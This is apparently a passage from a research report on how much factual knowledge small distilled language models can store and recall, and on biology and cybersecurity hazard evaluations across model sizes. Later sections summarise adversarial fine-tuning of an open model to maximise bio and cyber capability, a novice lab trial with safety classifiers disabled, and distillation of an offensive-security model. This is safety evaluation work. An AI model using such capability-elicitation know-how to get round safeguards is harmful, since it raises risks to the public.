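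Useless text reduced the model's storage of facts the most. Allen-Zhu and Li mixed biographies with seven times as much text about 100 million other invented people, most of whom appeared at most once. After 100 exposures to the useful biographies, the model had stored about 20 times less of them than it did without the junk. Even after 1,000 exposures, it had stored 1.3 times less than after 100 exposures without the junk. Highly repetitive junk about only 1,000 people did no harm. Adding a special marker to the start of each useful passage cut the shortfall after 100 exposures from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2, because the model learned which passages to store.

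Web text contains many details that appear only once, so a general model may learn uncommon facts far less efficiently than the 2-bit figure suggests. A developer who trains a student model on a single subject can leave out most of the useless text.

### Why another method gives 3.6 bits

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, got a higher figure by training models on strings of random tokens. Each string had 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048, so a token carried 11 bits and a string 704. Because the tokens were random, a model could improve its predictions only by memorising them.

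Morris and colleagues trained models with 100,000 to 20 million parameters on larger and larger sets of strings. The amount memorised rose with the size of the set until it reached a ceiling of about 3.6 bits per parameter. A model with 6.86 million parameters memorised at most 25.1 million bits, equivalent to about 36,000 strings. Using 32 bits for each weight instead of 16 raised the average ceiling only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

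The two experiments measure different things. A model trained on biographies has to learn English sentences, recognise a fact in many wordings and attach it to the right name, but only the names and attributes are counted. With random strings, every token counts, and the model only has to predict each string exactly as it appeared in training. Morris and colleagues also trained for much longer, passing a set of 100,000 strings through the model about 20,000 times. Their figure is the better estimate of raw memory, but the 2-bit figure is the better guide to how many facts a model can recall when asked.

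Ordinary text needs a correction, because a model can predict some of it without having memorised it. A model that can do arithmetic may complete a sum it has never seen. Morris and colleagues therefore compared the trained model's probability for a text $x$ with that of a reference model, which stands for general knowledge:

$$M(x) = \log_2 \max\{p(x),\, p_{\text{ref}}(x)\} - \log_2 p_{\text{ref}}(x)$$

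If the reference model gives a sentence a probability of 1 in 1,000 and the trained model gives it 1 in 10, the trained model has memorised $\log_2 100$, or about 6.6 bits, of that sentence. If it does no better than the reference, it has memorised none of it. On real text, models memorised individual passages until they reached capacity, then began to lose some of those details and learn general patterns.

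### Later measurements

Work from 2025 and 2026 has mostly not changed the 2-bit figure. One apparent exception is *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026), in which Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues trained small models on random facts with up to 40,000 exposures, 40 times as many as Allen-Zhu and Li used, and looked for the narrowest network that could memorise everything. The required width grew only with the logarithm of the number of facts, which suggests that large models could hold far more than previously thought.

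However, that result doesn't count the parameters in the table that converts tokens into numbers. Basareh and colleagues gave every entity its own token, so the table grew with the dataset. To memorise 49,920 facts, the largest number they tried, a model needed fewer than 5,000 parameters outside the table and more than 300,000 inside it. When they counted all the parameters, storage levelled off at 2.04 to 2.19 bits per parameter. A language model normally has a fixed vocabulary and can't add a row to its table for every new person or place, so the logarithmic result gives little reason to expect more from a four-billion-parameter model.

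The figure depends on the task. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye (2026) adapted Morris and colleagues' method to small models that had to memorise random answers to short number problems. They measured only 0.785 bits per parameter.

Changing the architecture may not help a small model store more facts either. In *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025) built models that run the same layers several times on each token. Their models with 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters matched ordinary ones of 4 and 8 billion on most benchmarks. In controlled tests, looping helped models combine facts, but looped and ordinary models both stored about 2 bits per parameter. This fits the idea behind VibeThinker-3B that reasoning takes fewer parameters than knowledge.

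### The arithmetic for four billion parameters

At 2 bits per parameter, a model with four billion parameters can store 8 billion bits, or 1 GB of facts. Allen-Zhu and Li believe that English Wikipedia and all English textbooks together contain fewer than 14 billion bits. If so, the model has room for at least 57 per cent of that information.

That comparison is much less certain than the 2-bit measurement. Allen-Zhu and Li counted 4.5 billion words in Wikipedia and allowed for 100,000 textbooks of 160,000 words each, a total of 20.5 billion words. They don't explain how they converted words into bits, and their limit allows less than 0.7 bits per word. At one bit per word, a four-billion-parameter model would have room for only 39 per cent of the text. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites a far more pessimistic estimate, that memorising every fact in Wikidata, Wikipedia's sister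 database, would take about 1,000 billion parameters and 100 passes through the data. Basareh and colleagues argue that the models in the experiments behind that estimate were trained for too short a time.

A mixture-of-experts model with a trillion total parameters can hold about 1.5 trillion bits, since it stores 1.3 times less than 2 bits per parameter. If it used more than about half of 1 per cent of that capacity, it would store more than a four-billion-parameter model can hold. Distillation can't raise the smaller model's capacity, so a student of that size can't recover a frontier model's breadth of knowledge.

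By contrast, a specialist in a narrow field such as railway history might need a million facts of 50 bits each, or 50 million bits in total. Fifty bits per fact is a generous estimate, since a whole invented biography contains about that much information. The table shows how much of a four-billion-parameter model those facts would fill if the rates measured in small models still hold at this size.

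| Condition | Bits per parameter | Total storage (billion bits) | Share filled by the field |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 exposures, 16-bit or 8-bit weights | 2 | 8 | 0.6% |
| 100 exposures | 1 | 4 | 1.3% |
| Rounded to 4 bits (Allen-Zhu and Li) | 0.7 | 2.8 | 1.8% |
| Rounded to 4 bits (Paudel and Sheshappanavar) | 0.14 | 0.6 | 9% |
| 100 exposures, seven-eighths junk | 0.05 | 0.2 | 25% |

The field's facts fit in every case, even in the last two rows, which are very pessimistic. The largest model in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments had an eighth as many parameters, so the percentages could be wrong, but they would have to be off by a factor of four or more before a million facts failed to fit.

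### How much text the facts would need

Allen-Zhu and Li's dataset of a million people is about the same size as this imaginary field, so their training run gives a reasonable estimate of the text required. The run took 870,000 steps, each with 192 passages of 512 tokens, or about 86 billion tokens in total. That is 20 times what DeepSeek used for its R1 students, but less than 0.25 per cent of Qwen3's pretraining data.

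Much of this text can be repetition. In another version of the experiment, the open model LLaMA 2 rewrote each biography 40 times. A model trained 25 times on each rewrite stored almost as much as before. The rewrites for a million people came to 22 GB, or very roughly 5 billion tokens.

A thousand exposures may also be far more than a narrow field needs, because that figure comes from models that were nearly full. Song and Ye found that the number of passes their models took to memorise random answers depended on $f$, the share of the model's capacity that the answers would fill:

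$$T \approx 12.07\,e^{11.1 f}$$

A dataset that filled half of the model's capacity took about 3,100 passes to learn, while one that filled 2 per cent took about 15. The models were tiny and saw each problem in only one form, so these numbers don't carry over directly to facts in English, but they make it likely that a model with plenty of spare capacity learns much faster than a full one.

Getting a million correct facts is the harder problem. A teacher model can pass on only the facts it has learned and will output, and a student model has no way to distinguish a true statement from a confident mistake. The invented biographies avoided this problem because the researchers had the complete list of facts before training began.

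### From invented facts to expertise

Some differences between real and invented facts raise the estimate, and others lower it. Many real facts are related, which can save space. For example, if station A is next to station B, then B is next to A, so a model that sees both versions in training may not have to store them separately. When Basareh and colleagues trained models on both versions of facts like this, or on facts that followed from two others, the models could use narrower networks than they needed for random facts.

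However, the biography models had nothing else to learn. A useful specialist also needs parameters for grammar, general knowledge and the ability to follow a question. *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (2026) argues that such structured knowledge crowds out random facts, leaving room for orders of magnitude fewer of them than the parameter count suggests. A 100-fold reduction would cut the 8 billion bits to 80 million, and the railway facts would fill more than half of that. The paper offers the crowding-out claim as an argument for its theoretical model, not as a measurement, but it is the best reason to doubt that the field would fit as easily as the table implies.

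Students also normally start from a trained base model, whereas Allen-Zhu and Li started from random weights. Gekhman and colleagues found that fine-tuning a trained model on unfamiliar facts was slow and damaged its recall of older ones. Mixing the new facts with general text might protect the old knowledge, though the junk-data experiments suggest it could slow the learning.

The figure of a million facts is a guess, since nobody has counted what a real specialist knows. Ten million would still fill only 6 per cent of the model at the 2-bit rate. But much of a specialist's knowledge doesn't take the form of a name, an attribute and a value. A railway historian judges whether a source is reliable, notices when a date looks wrong and knows which archive to try next. The biography experiments don't measure how many parameters these skills take, or how many examples a student would need to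 learn them.

A model also doesn't necessarily learn every fact it has room for. The training text of a general four-billion-parameter model covers many subjects, so an obscure fact may appear only a few times among trillions of tokens. The model may therefore recall far less about a specialist field than it could store.

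## What models of different sizes can recall

In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Bojie Li, chief scientist at the start-up Pine AI, put 1,400 factual questions to 201 models to test how much they had learned. He used 93 open models, ranging from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, to work out how recall depends on size.

He chose facts that a model must have stored because it can't work them out, such as the year the town of Eliot in Maine dates from (1810). GPT-5 wrote about 400 of the questions, but most of these were easy because a model can't write questions about facts it hasn't learned. Most of the harder questions came from Wikidata or were about the work of particular computer scientists.

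Bojie Li then used six models of increasing size, from Qwen2.5 0.5B to Gemini 3.1 Pro, to sort the questions into seven tiers of 200. A question went into the first tier if the smallest model could answer it, into the second if the next model could but the smallest couldn't, and so on. None of the six could answer the questions in the seventh tier, such as which country contains Tadekho Hill (Canada). A model's overall score is the average of its scores in the seven tiers. All figures in the table are percentages.

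| Model | Total parameters | Overall | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 | Tier 4 | Tier 5 | Tier 6 | Tier 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 4B | 28.9 | 92 | 73 | 26 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3B | 31.8 | 95 | 88 | 31 | 7 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 4B | 33.0 | 98 | 79 | 26 | 7 | 6 | 3 | 13 |
| Ministral 3B | 3B | 36.5 | 96 | 89 | 40 | 11 | 11 | 3 | 5 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 31B | 47.0 | 99 | 99 | 68 | 34 | 13 | 9 | 8 |
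| DeepSeek V4 Pro (thinking) | 1.6T | 77.3 | 100 | 99 | 97 | 96 | 84 | 46 | 18 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | Not public | 83.4 | 100 | 100 | 98 | 98 | 94 | 72 | 22 |

The four small models did almost as well as the largest models in the first tier and fairly well in the second. In the fourth tier, which includes questions like the founding year of Lawrence Heritage State Park, they answered 5 to 11 per cent correctly, while the largest models answered nearly all correctly. The small models' overall scores overstate their recall of obscure facts. Perfect marks in the first two tiers are worth 28.6 per cent overall, so most of the small models' points came from facts that nearly every model can recall.

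Scores in the seventh tier mean very little. SmolLM2, with 0.36 billion parameters, got 18 per cent, the same as DeepSeek V4 Pro. That must be mostly luck, because a question about a researcher gives half a mark for naming the right field, and some fields are easy to guess.

### Size and score

Across the 93 open models, the score rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the size:

$$A = 0.242 + 0.159 \log_{10} N$$

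Here $A$ is the overall score as a fraction and $N$ is the total number of parameters in billions. The formula predicts a score of 34 per cent for a 4B model and 72 per cent for a trillion-parameter model, and each doubling of size adds about 5 points. Size accounts for 91 per cent of the variation in scores ($R^2 = 0.910$).

The line is straight partly because of how Bojie Li defined the tiers. Each of the open models he used for sorting is 4 to 15 times as large as the one before, and each step adds roughly one tier to what a model can answer. But he didn't use most of the 93 models for sorting, and they fall near the line too. When he left out each model in turn and predicted its size from its score, the prediction was typically wrong by a factor of about 1.5.

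Models of similar size can still differ a lot, evidently because training matters as well. Ministral 8B scored 45.9 per cent and Qwen2.5 7B scored 34.4 per cent, a gap that would normally require a fivefold difference in size.

Among 41 mixture-of-experts models, total parameters predicted scores better than active parameters, with an $R^2$ of 0.67 against 0.41. Sturb and LawrenceC (2026), in *Sanity-checking incompressible knowledge probes*, point out that the active counts cluster in a narrow range, which makes them look like a worse predictor than they are. GPT-OSS-20b is still a useful example because it has about as many active parameters as the small models in the table have in total, but it scored 43.5 per cent, which the formula associates with a 16-billion-parameter model. The experiments with invented biographies suggested the same figure.

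The results also include two of DeepSeek's students. The 70B student scored 57.2 per cent, close to the 56.8 of Llama 3.3 70B, the model it started from, and well below the 70.3 of its teacher, R1. The 32B student scored 43.5 per cent, below the formula's prediction of about 48. DeepSeek trained both mostly on mathematics and code, so this wasn't an attempt to transfer facts, but the results don't suggest that a student picks up its teacher's wider knowledge from such training.

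Recall also depends on how often a fact appears in the training text. For the best-known institutions and places in the Wikidata questions, models gave the right name 73 per cent of the time but the right founding year only 47 per cent. A famous bridge's name appears on thousands of web pages, far more than give its opening year. A 4B specialist trained on plenty of text about one field could therefore recall much more of that field than the line for general models predicts.

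### The Densing Law

Small models have improved quickly at most things, and *Densing Law of LLMs* (2024) tries to put a rate on it. The law concerns a model's capability density:

$$\rho = \frac{N_{\text{eff}}}{N}$$

A model's density is $N_{\text{eff}}/N$, where $N$ is its real size and $N_{\text{eff}}$ is the size a reference model would need to match its benchmark scores. *Condensing Law of Security Information* (2026) reports that the Tsinghua University researchers who proposed the density law fitted it to 29 open base models and found that density doubled about every 3.3 months. Bojie Li uses a later figure of 3.5 months. At that rate, density grows about 11-fold in a year, and a new 4B model should match a 43B model from the year before.

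To see whether the same thing happens with obscure facts, Bojie Li added the release date to his formula:

$$A = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \log_{10} N + \beta_2 t$$

Here $t$ is in months. The estimate of $\beta_1$ is about 0.149, so doubling a model's size adds $0.149 \times \log_{10} 2$, or about 0.045, to its score. If density doubles every 3.5 months, $\beta_2$ should be $0.045 / 3.5$, or about 0.0129 a month, which is about 15 points a year.

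In 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026, $\beta_2$ was 0.0013, or 1.6 points a year. Its 95 per cent confidence interval ran from −0.0004 to 0.0033, so the true trend could easily be zero. Even at the top of that interval, recall per parameter would double about every 14 months, a quarter of the speed the law predicts.

Bojie Li compared this with developers' published scores on better-known tests. The last column shows how fast scores rose among models of the same size.

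| Test | Open models | $R^2$ with size | Points gained per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incompressible Knowledge Probes | 93 | 0.910 | 0.09 |
| SimpleQA | 10 | 0.904 | 0.03 |
| MMLU | 30 | 0.705 | 0.58 |
| MMLU-Pro | 25 | 0.689 | 0.82 |
| GPQA Diamond | 30 | 0.520 | 1.99 |

Scores on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, follow the same pattern as scores on Bojie Li's test, though the data cover only ten models. On GPQA Diamond, which also tests reasoning, models of a fixed size gained 2 points a month. This is another reason not to treat VibeThinker-3B's GPQA Diamond score as a measure of its factual knowledge.

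Sturb and LawrenceC agree that recall has stayed flat, but note that the Densing Law was never meant to cover recall. They also question the law itself because it measures ability per parameter and ignores computing power, so developers may have produced much of the trend by training small models for longer.

### How far to trust the questions

Bojie Li produced the first version of his study with AI agents in about four days and published it without review. Wrong answers lost marks in that version, but, contrary to the paper, his code raised any negative tier score to zero. This helped small models, which guess more. Sturb and LawrenceC also found 131 faulty or ambiguous questions, many about researchers who share a name with someone else.

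Fixing both problems cut the study's estimate of GPT-5.5's size from 9.7 trillion parameters to about 1.5 trillion. Bojie Li accepted the criticism and wrote that the method can't yet reliably estimate the size of closed models. His revised version, the source of the figures above, doesn't penalize wrong answers and leaves out 89 questions. Its estimate for GPT-5.5 ranges from 1.5 trillion to 15 trillion parameters.

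I would ignore those estimates. The results for small models don't depend on them, because those results come from models of known size. The trend over time also stayed flat, within 0.004 a month of zero, when Sturb and LawrenceC adjusted for developer and model family, when they dropped the open models used for sorting, and when they changed the scoring.

A remaining weakness of the scoring is that a model gets no marks when it declines to answer. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 61.9 per cent, below the older Opus 4.6 at 73.5 per cent, probably because the newer model declines more often. Google's small Gemma models almost never decline, so the real gap between small models and the frontier may be wider than the scores show.

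### A second set of questions

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) provides a check with different questions. The benchmark comes from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, and has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software, science and the humanities. One asks which county contained the farm in a 1963 Arkansas court case. Models have no tools and are told to admit when they don't know the answer.

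Among open models, accuracy clearly rose with size, but larger models did not consistently have lower hallucination rates. The hallucination rate is the share of a model's failures in which it gives a wrong answer rather than a partial one or none.

Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.5 small models* (2026) has the most useful comparison for the four-billion limit, because it covers two generations of the same family at the same size:

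| Model | General ability (index) | Factual accuracy (%) | Hallucination rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B (2507 version) | 18 | 12.7 | 84 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 27 | 12.8 | 80 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 32 | 14.7 | 82 |

The newer 4B model scored 50% higher than the older one on the company's index of general ability, which combines many benchmarks, but its factual accuracy rose by only a tenth of a point. This is only one pair of models, but the result matches the flat trend in Bojie Li's data.

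Larger open models show the same gap between general ability and recall. In Artificial Analysis' *Sub-32B open weights models now offer GPT-5 level intelligence* (2026), Qwen3.5 27B equals a medium-effort version of GPT-5 on general ability. On AA-Omniscience's main score, which subtracts the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones, it gets −42 and GPT-5 gets −10. The 397-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 gets −30. This score also depends on how readily a model guesses, so it measures recall less directly than accuracy does.

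Frontier models have meanwhile improved a lot. When AA-Omniscience came out in 2025, the best accuracy was 39 per cent. Claude Fable 5.2 now leads Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* with 79 per cent. The two scores aren't strictly comparable because v1.1 dropped the questions most models had come to answer correctly, but that made the test harder for most models, so the improvement is real. Nobody outside the leading companies knows how much of it came from larger models and how much from better data.

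### Stored facts and retrievable facts

A wrong answer can mean that a model never stored a fact, or that it stored the fact and failed to retrieve it. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David et al., 2026), a Google Research study, separated these cases for 13 models and 2,150 facts from Wikipedia.

To test storage, the researchers gave a model the text of an article up to the point where a fact appears. The model then either continued the text or answered a question about the fact placed straight after it. They counted a fact as stored if the model got it right in more than half of its attempts at either task. To test retrieval, they asked four questions without the article, two of them in reverse. For example, a model might correctly answer that Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club, but fail to name Oasis when asked which band played its first gig there. They counted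 a fact as known only if the model passed all four questions.

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95 to 98 per cent of the facts, but they failed to retrieve 26 to 34 per cent without thinking first, and 11 to 12 per cent with thinking. The problem for small models was storing the facts. Gemma 3 1B had failed to store 85 per cent of them, compared with 23 per cent for Gemma 3 27B. Gemma 3 4B was much more likely to have stored facts from popular articles than from obscure ones, a gap that nearly disappears in frontier models.

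Thinking mostly helps models retrieve facts they have already stored. In models trained to reason, it recovered 40 to 65 per cent of the facts that they had stored but couldn't retrieve directly, and no more than 20 per cent of those they hadn't stored. Bojie Li similarly found that thinking raised scores by an average of 2.3 points across 30 pairs of models, but didn't help in the most obscure tier.

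*Empty shelves or lost keys?* (Calderon and Yona, 2026), a summary that Google Research published in August, suggests that future gains in accuracy may come more from better use of what models already store than from larger models and more data. That makes sense for a frontier model. A small model stores much less, so better retrieval can recover less. Someone who wants a 4B student to know a frontier model's facts would first have to teach it the missing ones, and Gekhman and colleagues found that ordinary fine-tuning is a slow and damaging way to do that.

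The study leaves small models some room for improvement, because a model can store a fact and still fail to retrieve it. A 4B model's score on a factual test may therefore understate what is in its weights, although these failures made up a larger share of errors in the larger Gemma 3 models. The facts tested came from Wikipedia, which most developers include in their training data. Models probably store specialist facts from less common sources less well.

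### Looking facts up

All of these tests make a model answer from memory, but a model on a laptop can also search the web or files on the same machine. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* cites a peer-reviewed study by Mallen and colleagues (2023), which found that retrieval succeeds on less popular facts that models fail to recall.

OpenBallast, a project that publishes compact files of facts for local models, reports large gains from letting models look facts up in these files. It tested Gemma 4 models with 2, 4 and 12 billion parameters on about 50,000 questions. They answered 61, 66 and 68 per cent correctly from memory, and all three reached 87 to 91 per cent with a file. The 2B model with a 470 MB file beat the 12B model working from memory. Qwen3.5 models with 0.8 to 9 billion parameters scored 32 to 54 per cent from memory and 77 to 83 per cent with a file. The 4B Qwen model did better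 than the 9B when both had the file.

The project reported these figures for its own files. The questions also seem to have matched entries in the files, so the files usually contained the answer. Even so, the result is plausible, and it weakens any argument for safety that rests on how little a small model can store. A file of this size fits easily on a phone and works offline. If the model can answer a question using the file, it makes no practical difference that the knowledge didn't come from distillation.

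Kang and colleagues' results were less favourable, with their 32B model staying ahead of the 3B student when both could search. Differences between the studies' tasks probably explain much of the difference in results. OpenBallast describes its lookup as "non-generative", which suggests that its model didn't have to write the searches, whereas Kang and colleagues' students did.

A model needs some knowledge to decide what to search for. Jackson and colleagues give the example of acronyms, which a model must understand before it can search efficiently. Similarly, access to the rest of the FreeBSD code would have helped a model judge the corrected function only if the model suspected that a definition elsewhere mattered.

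A model must also recognise when it doesn't know something. When Qwen3.5 4B failed to answer a question correctly, it gave a wrong answer 80 per cent of the time instead of declining, and a model that is confident in a wrong answer is unlikely to look it up. Developers can reduce this problem through training. LFM3-1.7B has a hallucination rate of 8 per cent on the current version of AA-Omniscience, one of the lowest of any model. A model can get a low rate by declining nearly every question, but that is a reasonable starting point for a model that can search for the answer.

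A model that finds a document must still judge whether to rely on it, as Kang and colleagues' results with smaller student models showed. OpenBallast reports that its files cut hallucination on answerable questions from 24 to 7 per cent but made models invent more answers to unanswerable ones. This may be because the models treat the file as if it contains an answer.

Some expertise isn't in any document. An experienced technician can tell from the look of a sample that a procedure is going wrong, but may never have written down how. A search can't find knowledge that was never recorded. Frontier models have the same limitation, since they also learn mostly from text, but a large model may have absorbed scattered hints from thousands of lab notes and forum posts that a small one would have to find one at a time.

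## Biology and cyber hazard tests across model sizes

Small models recall fewer facts than large ones, which matters for safety if it is also true of dangerous subjects. The most common test of such knowledge is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The questions are harmless in themselves, but cover knowledge related to what an attacker would need.

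In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) gave the test to Meta's Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 405 billion parameters. They counted the option to which a model assigned the highest probability as its answer, so even a model that would normally decline to answer got a score.

### Scores by size

Each question has four options, so guessing alone scores about 25 per cent. Suppose a model knows the answers to a share $k$ of the questions and guesses the rest. Its score $s$ is then $k + (1-k)/4$, which gives

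$$k = \frac{s - 0.25}{0.75}$$

The table shows the published scores in per cent, with $k$ in brackets.

| Model | Biology | Chemistry | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 51 (35) | 37 (16) | 34 (12) |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 57 (43) | 40 (20) | 36 (15) |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 67 (56) | 44 (25) | 41 (21) |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 66 (55) | 46 (28) | 40 (20) |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 75 (67) | 50 (33) | 53 (37) |
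| Llama 3.1 8B | 73 (64) | 53 (37) | 46 (28) |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 81 (75) | 61 (48) | 61 (48) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 83 (77) | 67 (56) | 56 (41) |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 84 (79) | 64 (52) | 63 (51) |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 85 (80) | 73 (64) | 62 (49) |

Within each family, scores rise with size in all three subjects. The 3B Llama model scored 19 to 27 points below the 405B one, and correcting for guessing makes the difference look larger. In cybersecurity, the 3B model's score is 65 per cent of the 405B model's before the correction and 41 per cent after it. The correction is rough, because a model that can rule out one or two wrong options will score above 25 per cent on questions it can't answer.

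The 3B model came closest in biology, where its corrected score was 68 per cent of the 405B model's. This is partly because the largest models have almost stopped improving on that test. Going from 70 to 405 billion parameters added only 2 points. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives two other large models, Llama 4 Maverick and GPT-OSS-120b, 86 per cent each. If the test can't separate strong models from very strong ones, it will also understate how far behind a small model is.

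Models have more room to improve on the chemistry questions, where scores in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) range from 58.6 to 78.2 per cent. Even the lowest is well above the 3B Llama model's 46 per cent. There are only 408 questions, so each score has a margin of error of about 4 points.

Distillation did not close these gaps. Meta trained its 1B and 3B Llama models partly on the token probabilities of its 8B and 70B models, yet the 3B model still scored 17 points below the 70B model in biology and 21 points below it in chemistry. Meta was aiming for good general models, though, and a small model distilled on a single subject might come closer.

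A newer small model would probably score higher than these 2024 models. Qwen2.5 1.5B already matched a Llama model twice its size. *CyberCertBench* (2026), which uses questions from cybersecurity certification exams, also found that scores rise with size, but that Qwen3 14B came close to Llama 3.1 405B. Recall of obscure facts has not improved like this at a fixed size. Exam questions probably depend more on common concepts, which a small model can learn from better training data.

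### What the questions leave out

A multiple-choice test only requires a model to recognise the right answer, which is easier than producing it. The *Beam Model Technical Report* points out that the chemistry questions also don't test whether a model can use its knowledge in a task with several steps, or whether it would help someone who asked. Dombrowski and colleagues would have preferred realistic dangerous requests with expert answers, but they know of no such benchmark and note that publishing one could be a security risk.

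Cybersecurity is easier to test directly, because a program can check whether an attack on a practice system worked. *CT0* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2026) distilled a 4B model, alias3-micro, from a larger open model and tested it on 171 subtasks from Cybench's 40 security challenges. Each model had one five-step attempt at each subtask. Guessing almost never works on such tasks, so the scores don't need to be corrected for it.

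| Model | Total parameters | Subtasks solved (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 4B (before training) | 4B | 7.6 |
| alias3-micro (after distillation) | 4B | 21.1 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 8B | 12.7 |
| alias3-mini | 30B | 40.9 |
| alias3-max | 800B | 56.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Not public | 29.2 |

Distillation nearly tripled the 4B model's score and closed 28 per cent of its gap to the 800B model. The distilled model also came within about 8 points of Claude Opus 5.5, but this is weak evidence of recovery because five steps are very few for a security challenge, and Anthropic's Mythos has completed every Cybench task under other conditions. Mayoral-Vilches works for Alias Robotics, which makes the alias models.

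The training made the 4B model worse at some other security work. When it wrote out its answers, its accuracy rose from 71 to 89 per cent in reviewing Java code but fell from 72 to 60 per cent in spotting phishing emails. It also extracted facts about vulnerabilities less reliably.

### A laboratory trial with novices

Biology is harder to test directly, because much of the work is done by hand. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in which 153 people with little or no laboratory experience attempted five tasks over eight weeks. Together, the tasks model the work of producing a virus. All the participants could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers turned off.

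Of the 77 people with AI, 4 completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it. The two groups did not differ significantly on this measure (P = 0.759) or on any single task.

The trial can't rule out a useful benefit from AI. Hong and colleagues had expected success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it, but so few people completed the tasks that the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. They later pooled the tasks and estimated that AI makes a novice 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical one, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also tended to get further through the steps of each task, and 69 per cent of them managed to grow cells, compared with 55 per cent of those without it.

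Even so, the effect is small for models that were already beating experts on biology benchmarks. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not recognise a wrong answer or know what to ask next. Some skills are also easier to learn by watching, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

A general 3B model contains much less knowledge than the models in the trial, so it would probably have helped these people less. It might even have hindered some of them, because small models often give confident wrong answers when they lack the relevant information.

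But the trial doesn't show that weak models are safe. A trained biologist could catch a model's mistakes and might get more out of it than a novice could. A small model specialised in one field might also know more about it than the general models of 2025 did, and their results would then set no upper limit on its usefulness. The trial also doesn't measure what today's frontier models can do, so it can't show how much a student model would gain by matching them. However, Hong and colleagues supplied a fully equipped laboratory and simplified some tasks, so a novice working alone would face further obstacles.

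### OpenAI's worst-case study

Before releasing GPT-OSS-120b in August 2025, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous a skilled attacker could make it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained the model further to make it as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. They assumed an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget in the millions of dollars.

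The main comparison was with o3, one of OpenAI's best closed models at the time. On OpenAI's four biology tests, the strengthened model beat o3 by one point on one and did worse on the other three. On four tests from SecureBio, a non-profit, the two were about equal on average. The strengthened model was generally the best open model in biology by a small margin, but the other open models had not received the same extra training. It did worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols.

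OpenAI had judged o3 below its "High" risk level, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help to create known threats. Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing GPT-OSS-120b would add little to the existing risk.

In cybersecurity, the extra training made hardly any difference. On simulated computer networks, neither the strengthened model nor o3 completed any exercise without hints. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the failures to general weaknesses, such as poor time management and giving up on promising approaches too soon, rather than to a lack of security skills.

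They also tried distillation by fine-tuning GPT-OSS-120b on an o3 precursor's successful solutions to security challenges, but its performance did not improve. This is one of the few published attempts to distil a hazardous skill from a model near the frontier, and the student had almost 30 times as many parameters as this report's limit of four billion.

However, this result is weak evidence that such distillation can't work, because the solutions came from fewer than 264 challenges and GPT-OSS-120b had already been trained extensively as an agent. Imitation helped the Linux agent far more, but that agent started from a much weaker model and practised a much narrower task. A teacher's examples seem to help most when the student has an obvious skill to learn and is tested on tasks close to it.

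#### Knowledge and reasoning

Wallace and colleagues note among their study's limitations that "many harmful capabilities come from synthesizing world knowledge, rather than reasoning". They therefore thought further pretraining on relevant text might have made their model more dangerous than reinforcement learning alone did.

The study didn't test this remark. If it is right, it counts against the claim that a tiny student could recover a frontier model's dangerous capabilities, because small models lack knowledge more than anything else. VibeThinker-3B's skill at contest mathematics would then be a poor guide to what a model of its size could do in biology.

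Limited storage is only a partial safeguard, because much of the strengthened model's improvement in biology in the same study came from access to a web browser, and a small model can look things up too. It would still have to combine what it found, which is the "synthesizing" part of the remark. Wallace and colleagues thought even small open models might one day reach the High level if progress continued at a similar pace.

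### Removing attack material from Kimi K3.1 Pro

If dangerous abilities depend on knowledge, developers might be able to prevent them by leaving out the relevant training data. Moonshot tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open model with about 3 trillion parameters that it announced in October 2026. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results of Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws:

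| Model | Tasks solved (%) |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 (the previous model) | 33.3 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, attack material kept | 90.5 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, attack material removed | 81.0 |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7 |

Removing the material doubled the failure rate from 9.5 to 19 per cent, but the released model kept about five-sixths of the improvement over K3. The difference could be wider on harder tasks, because a model that solves 90 per cent of the tasks in this test is already close to the maximum score.

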